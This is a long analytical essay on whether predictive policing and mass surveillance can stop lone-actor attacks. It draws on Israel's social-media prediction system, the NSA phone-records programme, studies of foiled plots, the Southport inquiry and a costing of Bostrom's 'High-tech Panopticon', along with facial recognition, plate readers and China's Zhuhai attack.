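Israel has used prediction against lone actors. After a wave of attacks by individual Palestinians began in autumn 2015, the army studied the attackers' backgrounds, the places they chose and what they did in the days beforehand. A senior military official told reporters that most of the attackers fitted one of three or four profiles, according to Capital FM (2016). Gilad Erdan, the minister for public security, later described an algorithm that combined violent posts on social media with details such as age and home town.

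Conditions were unusually good for prediction. Many similar attacks had happened in a small area within months, so analysts had recent cases to learn from, and the base rate was presumably much higher than one in a million. A state looking for the first person to build a new kind of weapon would have neither advantage.

Erdan said that the system had caught more than 200 people who confessed to planning attacks, the Southeast Missourian reported. Officials counted 2,200 suspected lone attackers stopped in 2016, 1,400 in 2017 and an estimated 400 in 2018, according to Israel365 News' *Israeli Security Services Turn to Data Mining to Anticipate "Unorganized Threats"*. The Forward's *Israeli Social Media Monitoring Cuts Terror Attacks* reports that Israel also credits its methods with a fall of almost 80 per cent in attacks by young Palestinians.

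These figures cannot show how accurate the system was, mainly because the officials did not say how many false alarms there were. Some of the people counted as stopped attackers might never have attacked, and a confession in custody is weak evidence that they would have. The wave of attacks might also have subsided without the system.

The independent evidence is thinner and less favorable. Journalismfund.eu, which supports investigative reporting, describes an investigation that found hundreds of arrests over 18 months, many and perhaps most of them prompted by the prediction system. Israeli officials acknowledged that while some suspects were on their way to an attack, others might not have fully decided to commit one. Courts could not convict people of future crimes, so prosecutors charged some suspects with incitement on social media instead. A commentary from Hebrew University warns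 that unjustified treatment by the security forces may turn innocent people into criminals, in which case false alarms would raise the base rate.

The system scored posts, so it also could not find people who did not post. RUSI's *'Lone-wolf' Terrorist Attacks in Israel Create New Challenges for Intelligence*, on a series of attacks in 2022, notes that the attackers had no help from terrorist organisations and left no "social media trails". Someone who does not post might still show other warning signs, such as confiding in a friend.

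### What AI changes

Language models make reading text much cheaper. Older software could search messages for words like "bomb", but a language model can often distinguish a novelist's notes from an attack plan. AI companies already use automated tools to look for dangerous conversations with their chatbots.

Language models could most plausibly help the police by reviewing people whom a simpler test has flagged. At two hours per file, the 60,000 false alarms in the worked example would keep about 70 investigators busy for a year. A language model could read every file, look for innocent explanations and pass a few hundred files to investigators. A false alarm does much less harm if a computer closes the file than if police visit the person, though the agency would still have had to collect the person's private messages.

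Using language models to look for plotters would not change the base rate. If one person in a million is a plotter, a test that catches nearly all plotters must wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in a million for half its alarms to be real. Nobody appears to have published a study of how well language models find plotters, and such a study would be difficult because so few plotters are known.

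Police in the United States already act on software that flags people as suspicious, although the best-documented systems analyse driving patterns, not text. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) revealed that the Border Patrol runs number-plate records through an algorithm that flags cars based on their origin, destination and route. Agents then ask local police to find a traffic offence as a reason to stop the driver. In 2022, deputies in Texas stopped Alek Schott after an overnight business trip, held him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing.

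There is no reliable success rate for these stops. The deputy who stopped Schott said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". A former agent in California claimed that 85 per cent of stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for, while a former official elsewhere knew of no successful seizures based on plate patterns alone. Even an 85 per cent success rate would fall sharply for rarer crimes. If one car in 100 on those roads carried contraband and one person in a million were a plotter, an equally accurate test for plotters would be right about once in 1,800 alarms.

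Private companies now sell similar tools. *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025) describes how Flock, which runs a nationwide network of plate readers, began offering police a tool that looks for suspicious movements. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that plate readers also have more conventional uses, such as finding stolen cars. In those cases the police start with a known car, much as Jonas and Harper would have them start with a known suspect.

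*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns "Suspicious"* (Stanley, 2026) describes a traffic stop in September 2025. An officer pulled over Grace Knowles, who was on a road trip, and said she had stayed too long in the left lane. He later told her that he worked with the FBI and that a scan of her license plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". His system had no record of her car in New Orleans, so he had thought she was lying about having been there. He relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum.

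Human review is supposed to catch such mistakes, but reviewers who cannot see the reasons for a score have little basis for questioning it. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) cites an immigration officer who testified that a raid had followed a lead from software that rates how likely people are to be at an address. The officer did not know what data the rating was based on.

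Pretexts also make errors harder to count. If a stop turns up nothing and the police report mentions only a left-lane violation, the people running the software don't learn of the false alarm and cannot work out how often the software is wrong.

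## What has stopped attacks and what has missed them

In the United States, the authorities have usually learned of terrorist plots from people rather than databases. An acquaintance calls the police, a plotter unknowingly tries to recruit an informant, or an officer investigating another crime finds the plans.

### How American plots came to light

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) used news reports, court records and existing databases to compile 86 terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. It included only plots meant to cause casualties or cripple critical infrastructure, and excluded hoaxes and cases that ended in acquittal. The authorities stopped 68 of the plots in advance, and 18 went ahead. For each of the 68, the study identified what had first drawn attention to the plot.

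| First clue | Foiled plots |
|---|---|
| Report of a specific plot | 29 |
| Links to known terrorists or earlier terrorist acts | 17 |
| Investigation of another crime | 12 |
| Report of suspicious activity | 10 |

Police forces and federal investigators supplied the first clue in 35 cases, members of the public in 20 and intelligence agencies in 13. The reports of specific plots included 12 tips from the public and 12 cases in which a would-be terrorist approached an undercover agent or informant. Officers discovered six plots by luck while handling matters such as a traffic stop or a parole violation. Stockpiles of weapons or bomb materials never provided the first clue, although searches often turned them up later.

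Strom and colleagues estimate that the United States stops about 80 per cent of such plots. That would be enough in the earlier example with 100,000 able people, which required 58 per cent, but far too low if everybody were able to cause a catastrophe. The true interception rate counts only attempts that would have worked if nobody had stopped them, so it may well be lower. If half of the 68 foiled plots would have failed anyway and all 18 that were not foiled were serious, the rate was about 65 per cent. The rate also depends on how hard police look. The estimate excludes more than 135 smaller attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups. Police gave these attacks a lower priority and foiled none of them.

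Nearly 30 per cent of the plots by lone actors went ahead, compared with 16 per cent of those by groups. A group has to recruit, meet and communicate, and each of these gives an informant a chance to infiltrate it. The higher rate for lone actors is worrying because the attacker Bostrom describes needs no accomplices.

In seven of the 18 plots that went ahead, the authorities already had a clue that might have helped them stop the attack. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot people at Fort Hood in 2009, the FBI read his emails with a radical cleric and decided that they were research for a paper. Almost a year before the Columbine school shooting of 1999, police drafted an affidavit to search the home of one of the killers, who had been bragging online about building bombs, but they never carried out the search.

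*39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2011), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, instead gives the credit "overwhelmingly" to better intelligence gathering and information sharing after 2001. The two accounts are partly compatible, because investigators can use wiretaps to complete a case that began with a neighbour's tip. In half of the foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied, the first clue was not enough to launch a full investigation. Investigators usually got the further evidence they needed from a search, surveillance or an undercover operation. But it came from links between databases or investigations in only three cases, though the researchers warn that public sources probably understate the contribution of secret sources.

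A larger collection of cases supports the same conclusion. RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* describes how researchers used 27 databases and web searches to find 640 American mass attacks and plots from 1995 to 2020, whatever the motive. According to WaterISAC's *Step-by-Step Guide to Prevent Shootings and other Attacks*, more than half were stopped before anyone got hurt, about two thirds of them because of reports from the public. The researchers also trained machine-learning models on the case descriptions to see what predicted casualties, but they learned nothing useful. Their best explanation for the results was that deadlier attacks had longer write-ups.

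### The bulk telephone records programme

The best-studied attempt to find terrorists with bulk surveillance is the phone records program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The agency collected records of which numbers Americans' phones connected with and when, but not what anyone said, and kept them for five years. An analyst would start with a number linked to a suspected terrorist, look up its contacts, then their contacts, and originally a third round. If each number had 100 contacts, three rounds could take in a million numbers.

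Analysts followed links from known suspects, as Jonas and Harper recommend, rather than attempting the kind of prediction that Chicago tried. But they did it in a database of everybody's calls. The case for the database therefore depends on whether holding everyone's records in advance worked better than asking phone companies for the records of particular suspects.

After Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in June 2013, President Obama said that the agency's surveillance had averted at least 50 threats. Peter Bergen and three colleagues tested such claims in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (New America, 2014) by examining the cases of 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism since 2001 who had been recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups. The phone records helped to start at most four of these cases (1.8 per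 cent), while surveillance of foreigners abroad under a different law, Section 702, played a part in 4.4 per cent. Informants, tips from local communities and targeted intelligence operations started most of the rest.

The government's main example of a case that depended on the phone records was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack. The FBI waited two months to tap his phone after the NSA linked his number to one in Somalia, although officials had argued that the database saved precious time.

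A reviewer for the national security website Lawfare called the study "fatally flawed". One weakness is that people charged in American courts are a poor sample of plots that the NSA might have helped to disrupt overseas, although that matters less for a programme built to find contacts inside the United States. Another is that public records did not show what had started the investigation for 62 of the 225 people, so the true number of cases could be higher than the four known.

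The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, could also look at classified evidence. Its chairman told Congress that the board could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and that it recommended closing the programme (Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*). A review group appointed by Obama had already concluded that investigators could readily have got the useful information in time with ordinary court orders.

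Intelligence officials replied that counting foiled plots was the wrong test, because the records also helped analysts map a suspect's network and rule people out. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said that after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, officials used such tools to check whether the bombers were part of a further plot against New York. He called this the "peace of mind" metric. The two dissenters on the five-member board also thought the programme could be valuable without having exposed an unknown plot.

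False alarms are the main obstacle to finding plotters, so a quick way to dismiss them could be very useful even if it never uncovered anybody. But phone records can only show that a person has no known contact with terrorists, which is what we would expect of a lone actor. Officials also did not show that they needed everyone's records to dismiss false alarms. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The episode is strong evidence against this programme but weaker evidence against bulk surveillance in general, because everyone's messages or purchases would reveal far more than a list of calls.

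### What other people know about lone actors

Lone actors often let other people know about their views or plans before they attack. In 2014 Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 79 per cent of cases, other people knew of the person's commitment to an extremist ideology, and in 64 per cent, family or friends knew that the person intended to attack. Gill (2019) reports in *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* that others knew of the person's grievances, extreme views and desire to hurt people in 86.5 per cent of cases.

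Researchers call this "leakage". A European study by the think tank RUSI (2016) also looked for changes in behaviour, which are harder to spot. It found them in 34 per cent of lone-actor terrorists, but in 50 per cent of the religiously inspired ones and only 15 per cent of those on the far right. A relative told to watch for somebody becoming visibly more extreme would therefore miss most far-right attackers.

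If everyone who heard of an intended attack reported it, and the police stopped every attack reported to them, they would stop about 64 per cent of attackers and leave more than a third free to act. Even that figure may be too high. The sample includes people whom the police caught while still planning, and people who talk about their plans are more likely to be caught. Friends interviewed after an attack may also remember a vague remark as a clear warning.

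These studies covered people who had already attacked, but the police have to judge a remark before they know whether the speaker will act on it. In the earlier example of 60 plotters among 60 million adults, about 38 plotters would tell somebody beforehand. If one in 10,000 other adults said something similar in a given year, out of anger or as a joke, the police could receive about 6,000 false reports, and about one report in 160 would concern a real plotter. That proportion is still six times higher than with the computer screening in the same example, and nobody would have to collect data on the whole population. The real number of false reports is unknown, because hardly anyone has studied people who say such things and then do nothing.

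### Southport

Sometimes the warnings do reach the authorities. On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old boy attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in northern England, with a kitchen knife. He murdered three girls, Elsie Dot Stancombe, Bebe King and Alice da Silva Aguiar, and tried to murder eight other children and two adults. The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by the former judge Sir Adrian Fulford, published its first-phase report on 13 April 2026. The inquiry calls the attacker AR.

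AR first came to police attention in October 2019, when he was 13, after he told the helpline Childline that he wanted to kill a pupil who he thought had bullied him. He admitted to officers he had taken a knife to school about ten times and would have used it if things had got bad enough. The school expelled him. His next school, The Acorns School, found him looking up American school shootings, and on 5 December it referred him to Prevent, the British programme meant to stop people being drawn into terrorism.

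Six days later AR took a taxi to his old school with a kitchen knife and a hockey stick he had modified as a weapon. He could not get to the boy he wanted to kill, so he hit another pupil with the stick. A court gave him a ten-month referral order, a sentence supervised by youth justice workers. Prevent closed its file in January 2020 after deciding that he raised no terrorism concerns and that other agencies were supporting him.

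The Acorns School referred him twice more in 2021, first over Instagram posts praising Colonel Gaddafi's rule in Libya and then over his reading about a terrorist attack at London Bridge. Prevent closed both referrals within about two weeks. Given what the counterterrorism police should have known, all three referrals should have gone to a Channel panel, where several agencies discuss a case together.

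In January 2022, AR used Amazon to order chemicals, laboratory equipment and castor beans, which contain the poison ricin. None of the items required an age check, and he had some of the parcels delivered to the house next door. By then he had also downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual twice, and no agency knew about the downloads, the orders or the deliveries.

On 17 March 2022 he went missing, and police found him on a bus with a kitchen knife. He told them that he had wanted to stab someone so that his social media accounts would be deleted, and he mentioned making poison. The two constables who dealt with him were still on probation and knew very little of his history, and they took him home. The police attributed the incident to his mental health and soon dropped their investigation. Within days, the county council's safeguarding hub also closed its file.

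Fulford concludes that the police would have arrested AR that day if they had properly understood his past. They would very likely have searched his home and found the castor beans and the manual.

AR later bought three machetes online, each time using someone else's driving licence. A week before the attack, his father begged a taxi driver not to take AR to his old school, and his parents then saw weapons in his room. They did not call the police because they did not want him to go into care or custody. Fulford finds that a report from them would have prevented the attack.

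He identifies five fundamental problems, each of which made the others worse. No agency took responsibility for the danger AR posed to other people. Agencies recorded and shared information badly. They excused his violence by attributing it to autism. They did little to find out what he was doing online. His parents obstructed the professionals and held back what they knew.

Fulford calls the first problem his most important conclusion. It arose because a boy who wanted to kill people but had no clear ideology did not fit any agency's job. Prevent was meant to stop people from being drawn into terrorism, child protection dealt mainly with harm to the child, and the council's family support service tried to keep families from needing child protection. Each agency could do its own job more or less as defined, see that others were involved and close the case. Fulford describes a "merry-go-round"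 of referrals, assessments and closures. The police would refer AR to the safeguarding hub and regard their part as finished, and they did not routinely hear what happened next.

Each handover also lost information, and AR's recorded risk fell while he was arming himself. In March 2020 a youth justice worker, apparently unaware that AR had said he intended to use his knives, rated his risk of causing serious harm as "medium". By December the rating was "low". When he changed schools in 2022, The Acorns School sent his new school a full file, which nobody opened until after the murders. In February 2024 a mental health worker wrote "none" on a form that asked whether he posed a risk to others.

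The agencies did not know that an attack was coming. But by March 2022 at the latest, they had enough information between them to justify an arrest and a search, from which they would have learned much more. Recognizing this required someone with access to the whole file, rather than better surveillance technology.

The inquiry made 67 recommendations. The most important is that the second phase should decide which single agency or structure should be in charge of children and young people who pose a high risk of serious harm. Fulford also wants a shared way to assess risk, and asks whether authorities should be able to monitor or restrict the internet access of young people above some threshold of danger. Other recommendations concern online platforms and schools, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains in *The Southport Inquiry recommends extending powers under the Online Safety Act* (2026).

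The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, responded in *The Southport Inquiry*, a statement to Parliament on the day of publication. She said the government had already revised Prevent's thresholds, introduced a new assessment framework and required a senior officer to approve closing repeat referrals. She also promised a new offence of planning an attack without an ideological motive. Counter Terrorism Policing admitted it had "contributed to the collective failure".

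On 30 June Mahmood wrote to Tim Jacques, the new Independent Prevent Commissioner, about the reforms (Home Office, *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent*, 2026). They should make it harder for Prevent to treat a third referral as if it were the first, but they do not settle who is responsible for a violent teenager whom Prevent turns away. The inquiry's second phase will not report on that until spring 2027.

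The 2021 shootings in Plymouth were an earlier case of this kind. Somebody had proposed referring the future attacker to Prevent, but officials saw no clear ideology, according to *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport*. Widening Prevent's remit would not stop every attack, however. Anderson (2025) reviewed Southport alongside the 2021 murder of the MP David Amess. Prevent had accepted Amess's killer, an Islamist, and then discharged him years before the murder.

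A serious weakness of the inquiry's method is that it studied one boy because he became a murderer, without comparing him with other violent or disturbed children who had similar files and never killed anyone. Prevent receives thousands of referrals a year. If officials treated everyone referred as Fulford thinks AR should have been treated, they would investigate many harmless people. Nobody can work out how many from the inquiry's evidence.

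This criticism applies most strongly to the findings about the three referrals. It is much weaker for the incident on the bus, where arresting AR would not have required a prediction because he was carrying a knife illegally and said that he had wanted to stab someone.

The claims about what would have happened next are also less certain than they sound. AR was 15 in March 2022, so a court might have given him a short sentence, and he could have been free by July 2024, though presumably under much closer supervision. Fulford acknowledges that the inquiry worked under considerable time pressure. The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry*, a commentary from a policing think tank, suggests that the police may feel they were treated relatively leniently compared with social care and health services.

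The parents' silence matters beyond this case because, if most warnings come from families and friends, the share of plots intercepted depends on what those people expect to happen after they call. A state that locked up everyone reported to it might stop more of the plotters it heard about, but people might report fewer of them. Strom and colleagues similarly think that profiling by race or religion could make people close to radical movements lose trust in the police.

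### Limits of the record

Most of what is known about foiled plots comes from the agencies that foiled them, which decide what to announce and have an interest in making their successes look important. New America examined three of the main cases that officials had used to defend the NSA and found that the officials had exaggerated the agency's role in two and the seriousness of the plot in the third. Informants and undercover agents add to the uncertainty, since some of the people who approached them might never have found a real accomplice. RAND counted a school threat as a foiled plot if the police considered it credible, and there were so many of these that it gave up trying to find them all.

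Secrecy makes preventive policing look less effective than it is. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that intelligence agencies publicise their successes less than their failures. Several public terrorism databases also leave out foiled attacks. Nobody can count the people who thought about an attack and gave up because they expected to be caught. If there are many of them, policing prevents far more attacks than any list of arrests suggests.

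Even a perfect record would contain too few plots to show whether the police could achieve the highest interception rates discussed earlier. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl 2011) lists 176 failed plots against American targets over 25 years, which Dahl believed was the most extensive collection of its kind. If no attacks had succeeded in that time, 176 failures would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the interception rate was above about 98 per cent, which is not enough to distinguish a rate of 98 per cent from one of 99.9995 per cent.

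Past attacks also killed far fewer people than the ones that worry Bostrom, whose threshold for devastation is over a billion deaths. The 198 mass public shootings in the United States since 1966 killed 1,410 people in total, according to CNA's *Trends and Recommendations Mass Public Shootings* (2026). Only seven of the 86 plots that Strom and colleagues collected involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

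A biological weapon might be easier to detect than a shooting, because making it could take months and require unusual supplies. But it might also be harder, because the people around the attacker would have to understand what they saw. AR's parents recognised the danger of his knives and machetes but did not understand the significance of the ricin. The neighbour who took in the castor beans complained only that the parcels kept coming to the wrong address.

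## Monitoring everyone all the time

Tips from family and friends have stopped many attacks, but a plotter who tells nobody about the plan gives them nothing to report. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" would record what everybody does and use software to look for preparations for an attack, so it would not need tips.

The name comes from a circular prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in the 18th century. A guard could look into any cell, and the inmates could not tell when he was looking. Bentham expected prisoners to behave because they might be under observation at any moment, so a few guards could control a whole prison. Such deterrence would not work on the apocalyptic residual. The modern version therefore has to actually watch everyone and intervene in time, which is much harder.

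### How it would work

In Bostrom's hypothetical system, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how people could use such a system. Wearers may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. Encrypted messaging does not protect a plotter, because the cameras record what people type and what appears on their screens.

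When the software finds something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that never closes, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can talk to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. The police might arrest the small fraction of people who carry on after repeated warnings.

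To protect privacy, the design includes software that blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors also watch the officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom suggests showing an anonymised clip to a kind of jury of 100 random citizens, and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

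How many innocent clips reached the authorities would depend heavily on how easily jurors became suspicious. If each citizen had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding an innocent clip suspicious, about 3 per cent of innocent clips would reach the authorities. If the chance were 10 per cent, more than half would.

### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is an annual budget for everything, including data transmission, storage, computing and staff, though some press reports took it for the price of the device. The budget comes to 2.4 cents an hour for someone awake 16 hours a day. Bostrom offers the figure only as an example of how far the cost might fall, and does not derive it.

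The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* puts world output in 2026 at about $126 trillion at market exchange rates, or $223 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 7.8 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Annual cost at $140 each | $1.09 trillion | $1.16 trillion |
| Share of GDP, market exchange rates | 1.2% | 0.9% |
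| Share of GDP, purchasing power parity | 0.8% | 0.5% |

So the claim held in 2019 only with GDP measured at purchasing power parity, and it now holds at market rates too. Much of the improvement is due to inflation, however. What cost $140 in 2019 costs roughly $180 today, and at that price the bill would again be about 1.2 per cent of GDP at market rates. Poor countries could not pay it themselves, because in a country with an annual output of $1,000 per person, $140 is 14 per cent of that output.

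Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly save money at this price, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. The savings depend on police using it against ordinary crime, but his argument from the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only a narrow power against acts that almost everybody rejects. If the system were confined to those acts, taxpayers would have to fund it purely as insurance.

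Monitoring everyone might still be worth the money. An event that cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade counts as "devastation", and it would cost at least five years' output. If monitoring costs 0.9 per cent of GDP a year, it breaks even on lost output alone by reducing the annual chance of such a disaster by about one in 550. That calculation leaves out the lives saved and the privacy that everyone would lose.

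### Who would review the alarms

If the software raised one false alarm per person per year, officers would have to review nearly 23 million alarms a day. At 50 reviews a shift, or just under ten minutes each, that would take about 450,000 officers on duty each day. To cover weekends, holidays and sickness, the stations would need to employ about 750,000 people. At $30,000 a year each, their pay would take less than $3 of the $140.

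But one false alarm per person per year is a very demanding target. Software that judged each waking minute separately would make about 350,000 judgements per person per year, and only one could be a false alarm. If it raised one false alarm per person per day instead, the stations would need 166 million officers on duty and about 275 million employees. Paying them would cost about $1,000 a year for each person monitored, seven times the budget for the whole system. Citizen juries would not reduce the work much, since even at one false alarm per person per year, everybody on Earth would have to watch 100 clips a year.

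Officers' boredom may be a harder problem than the number of officers needed. In the earlier example where everyone can cause a catastrophe, there are 200 serious attempts a year. If each person set off one false alarm a year, officers would see about 40 million false alarms for every real attempt, and the average officer would work for almost 4,000 years before seeing a real one.

People are bad at spotting things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Supervisors could keep surveillance officers alert by showing them staged plots, much as airport scanners occasionally display a fake weapon. Even so, if officers dismissed one real plot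 in 100, they could intercept at most 99 per cent of plots.

### Facial recognition and cameras in Britain

No country has anything like the freedom tag. The closest systems identify faces or cars in public places, usually to find somebody the police already want. Until recently, nobody looked at most of what ordinary cameras recorded. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) argues that AI has removed this limit and that all-pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets. Software can get through far more footage than people can, but that doesn't establish that it can recognise a plot in the footage.

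British police use live facial recognition, which compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist. If the software reports a match, officers nearby check it and decide whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, about three per 10,000 faces, according to the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of the arrests in the year to September 2025 concerned violence against women and girls.

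Live facial recognition makes few false matches. The Metropolitan Police reported 12 false alerts in a year (*Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). Its annual report gave a rate of 0.0003 per cent of faces scanned, or about one in 330,000. The Panopticon would need almost the same rate to limit false alarms to one per person per year. But matching a face to photographs on a list is much easier than identifying a first-time attacker, who is on no list. The rate also excludes wanted people whom the software failed to recognise.

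BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of ten false alerts involved black people. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The claim about significance is doubtful, because even if 40 per cent of the people scanned had been black, about three times their share of London's population, chance alone would produce an imbalance this large only about once in 80 times.

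The technology's effect on crime is harder to measure. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the police tested fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, and made about 170 arrests. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Crime was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier, according to police figures in the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London*. But the police gave no figure for a similar area without the cameras, and they had chosen Croydon partly because its crime rate was high, so crime might have fallen anyway.

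Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the police have also credited facial recognition with helping to bring London's murder rate to a record low. Many other things affect the number of murders, however. The police plan to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants them to wait for Parliament to legislate, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

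The evidence on ordinary security cameras is much better. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of evaluations that compared areas with and without cameras. On average, crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras relative to those without. The effect was largest in car parks and was not significant for violent crime. Cameras seem to work mainly by making thieves expect to be caught, which is the mechanism least likely to stop somebody willing to die. The Panopticon is meant to work by interception, so these results neither support nor refute it, but they cast doubt on any assumption that more cameras will eliminate violent crime.

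British ministers want the police to use more AI. In December 2025, Mahmood told Tony Blair in an interview that, as justice secretary, she had wanted to use AI to achieve what Bentham attempted with his panopticon, so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". The Critic's *Big Sister is watching you?* quotes her more fully, including a reference to "that part of the criminal justice system". As justice secretary, she was responsible for prisons and probation, so she was probably talking about offenders. Scottish Legal News' *Home secretary dreams of AI-powered 'panopticon'* says she appeared to suggest extending the idea to society at large, but also reports that Lord Katz, speaking for the government, denied any plan for "mass surveillance of the population".

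Actual policy is more modest than the remark. Police chiefs were evaluating about 100 AI projects in January 2026, according to UnHerd (2026). The magazine's contributor did not expect a panopticon, but did expect more badly written police reports. That month the government proposed a national body called Police.AI. In *Policing White Paper* (2026), the law reform charity JUSTICE welcomed the idea but said the body must be independent and do more than keep a public register of AI tools.

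### Number-plate cameras in the United States

Bostrom thought that society might drift towards total surveillance without a great shock, because each step was convenient. American number-plate cameras fit that description fairly well. Flock alone has more than 100,000 of them in the country, according to *What We Know*, a summary for the Pew Research Center (Seets, 2026). DeFlock The USA, a campaign against the cameras, puts the number at 120,000 across 49 states (*120,000 Plate Readers*, 2026).

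The legal magazine The Flaw reports that the network scans 20 billion vehicles a month. The United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, so each is scanned about twice a day on average. These scans can reveal where somebody lives and works, but they record far less than continuous video of that person would.

Flock is closer to the Panopticon in how it responds to a sighting. Its software sends alerts and directions to officers within seconds. Its tool for spotting suspicious movements does roughly the same job as the Panopticon's software, with far less data. But Flock's alerts can go directly to armed police, whereas the Panopticon has an officer who reviews the feed and can ask for an explanation before police set out.

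There is little evidence that plate readers prevent crime. Lum and colleagues (2011) ran a randomised trial of patrols with plate readers in crime hot spots in two parts of Virginia and found no significant effect on crime, although the trial used only a few patrol cars and its results may not apply to a national network. In a 2024 study, Flock credited its technology with helping to solve 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States, but an academic who had overseen the work later expressed concerns about it. Even if the figure is right, solving a crime afterwards would not be enough when the crime is an attack with a weapon of mass destruction.

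The drift toward wider surveillance has also met resistance. *Flock surveillance cameras are spreading across the US* (Popa, 2026) describes security flaws, misuse by police and camera poles that appeared in people's yards without notice. *Unless Flock is Reined In* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that dozens of cities have cancelled their contracts, Congress is considering cutting funding and some people have started destroying the cameras. A partial network can survive this resistance, but a system that needs almost everybody to take part would be much more vulnerable to it.

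### China and the Zhuhai attack

China has more surveillance cameras than any other country. In 2019 the research firm IHS Markit forecast that the world would have a billion by the end of 2021, with more than half in China, or over one for every three people there. State programmes called Skynet and Sharp Eyes connect cameras in cities and villages, often with facial recognition. The police can also draw on identity checks for train tickets, hotel rooms and phone numbers, and local governments divide neighbourhoods into small "grids" whose staff monitor residents.

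On 11 November 2024, a 62-year-old man drove a car into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai, in southern China, killing 35 and injuring 43. Police said he was angry about how a court had divided property in his divorce. The attack came the day before China's largest air show opened in the city, when security was presumably tighter than usual. Five days later, a former student killed eight people with a knife at a college in the eastern city of Wuxi.

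A state can evidently watch its public places closely and still miss a lone attacker whose preparations look ordinary. Driving to a sports centre is legal, and once the man drove at the crowd, the police had seconds to react. A freedom tag might have done better than street cameras because it would have recorded anything he said at home about his plans, though it would also have recorded many other people who were furious about their divorces.

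The attack does not show that surveillance fails against lone attackers in general. Nobody outside the Chinese state knows how many other attackers the police have stopped, and censors removed videos and discussion of this attack. A car attack is also close to the worst case for any camera network, because a car is an everyday object and needs no assembly.

After the attack, President Xi Jinping told officials to prevent such risks at their source and settle disputes early. Local authorities began looking for frustrated people who might take "revenge on society". Some used a checklist called the "four withouts and five failures". The "withouts" were, roughly, no spouse, children, job or property, and the "failures" included bad investments, broken relationships and mental illness.

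This was a search for motives, because the cameras had not helped detect preparations. It may have done some good where officials actually settled disputes. As a way to find attackers, it suffers from the base-rate problem because misfortune is so common. China's 2020 census counted more than 125 million one-person households. If 1 per cent of adults matched the checklist closely enough to worry an official, officials would have about 11 million people to watch, nearly all of them harmless.

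### Where the design breaks

The software has to distinguish preparations for an attack from lawful work. A biologist making a vaccine may use the same equipment and hand movements as one making a weapon. The difference might lie in a genetic sequence on a screen, which the tag would record but few officers could interpret. Asking the biologist for an explanation would not help much, because someone planning an attack in a laboratory would have a believable one ready. If the software flagged every ambiguous experiment, alarms would go off all day and officers would soon learn to ignore them.

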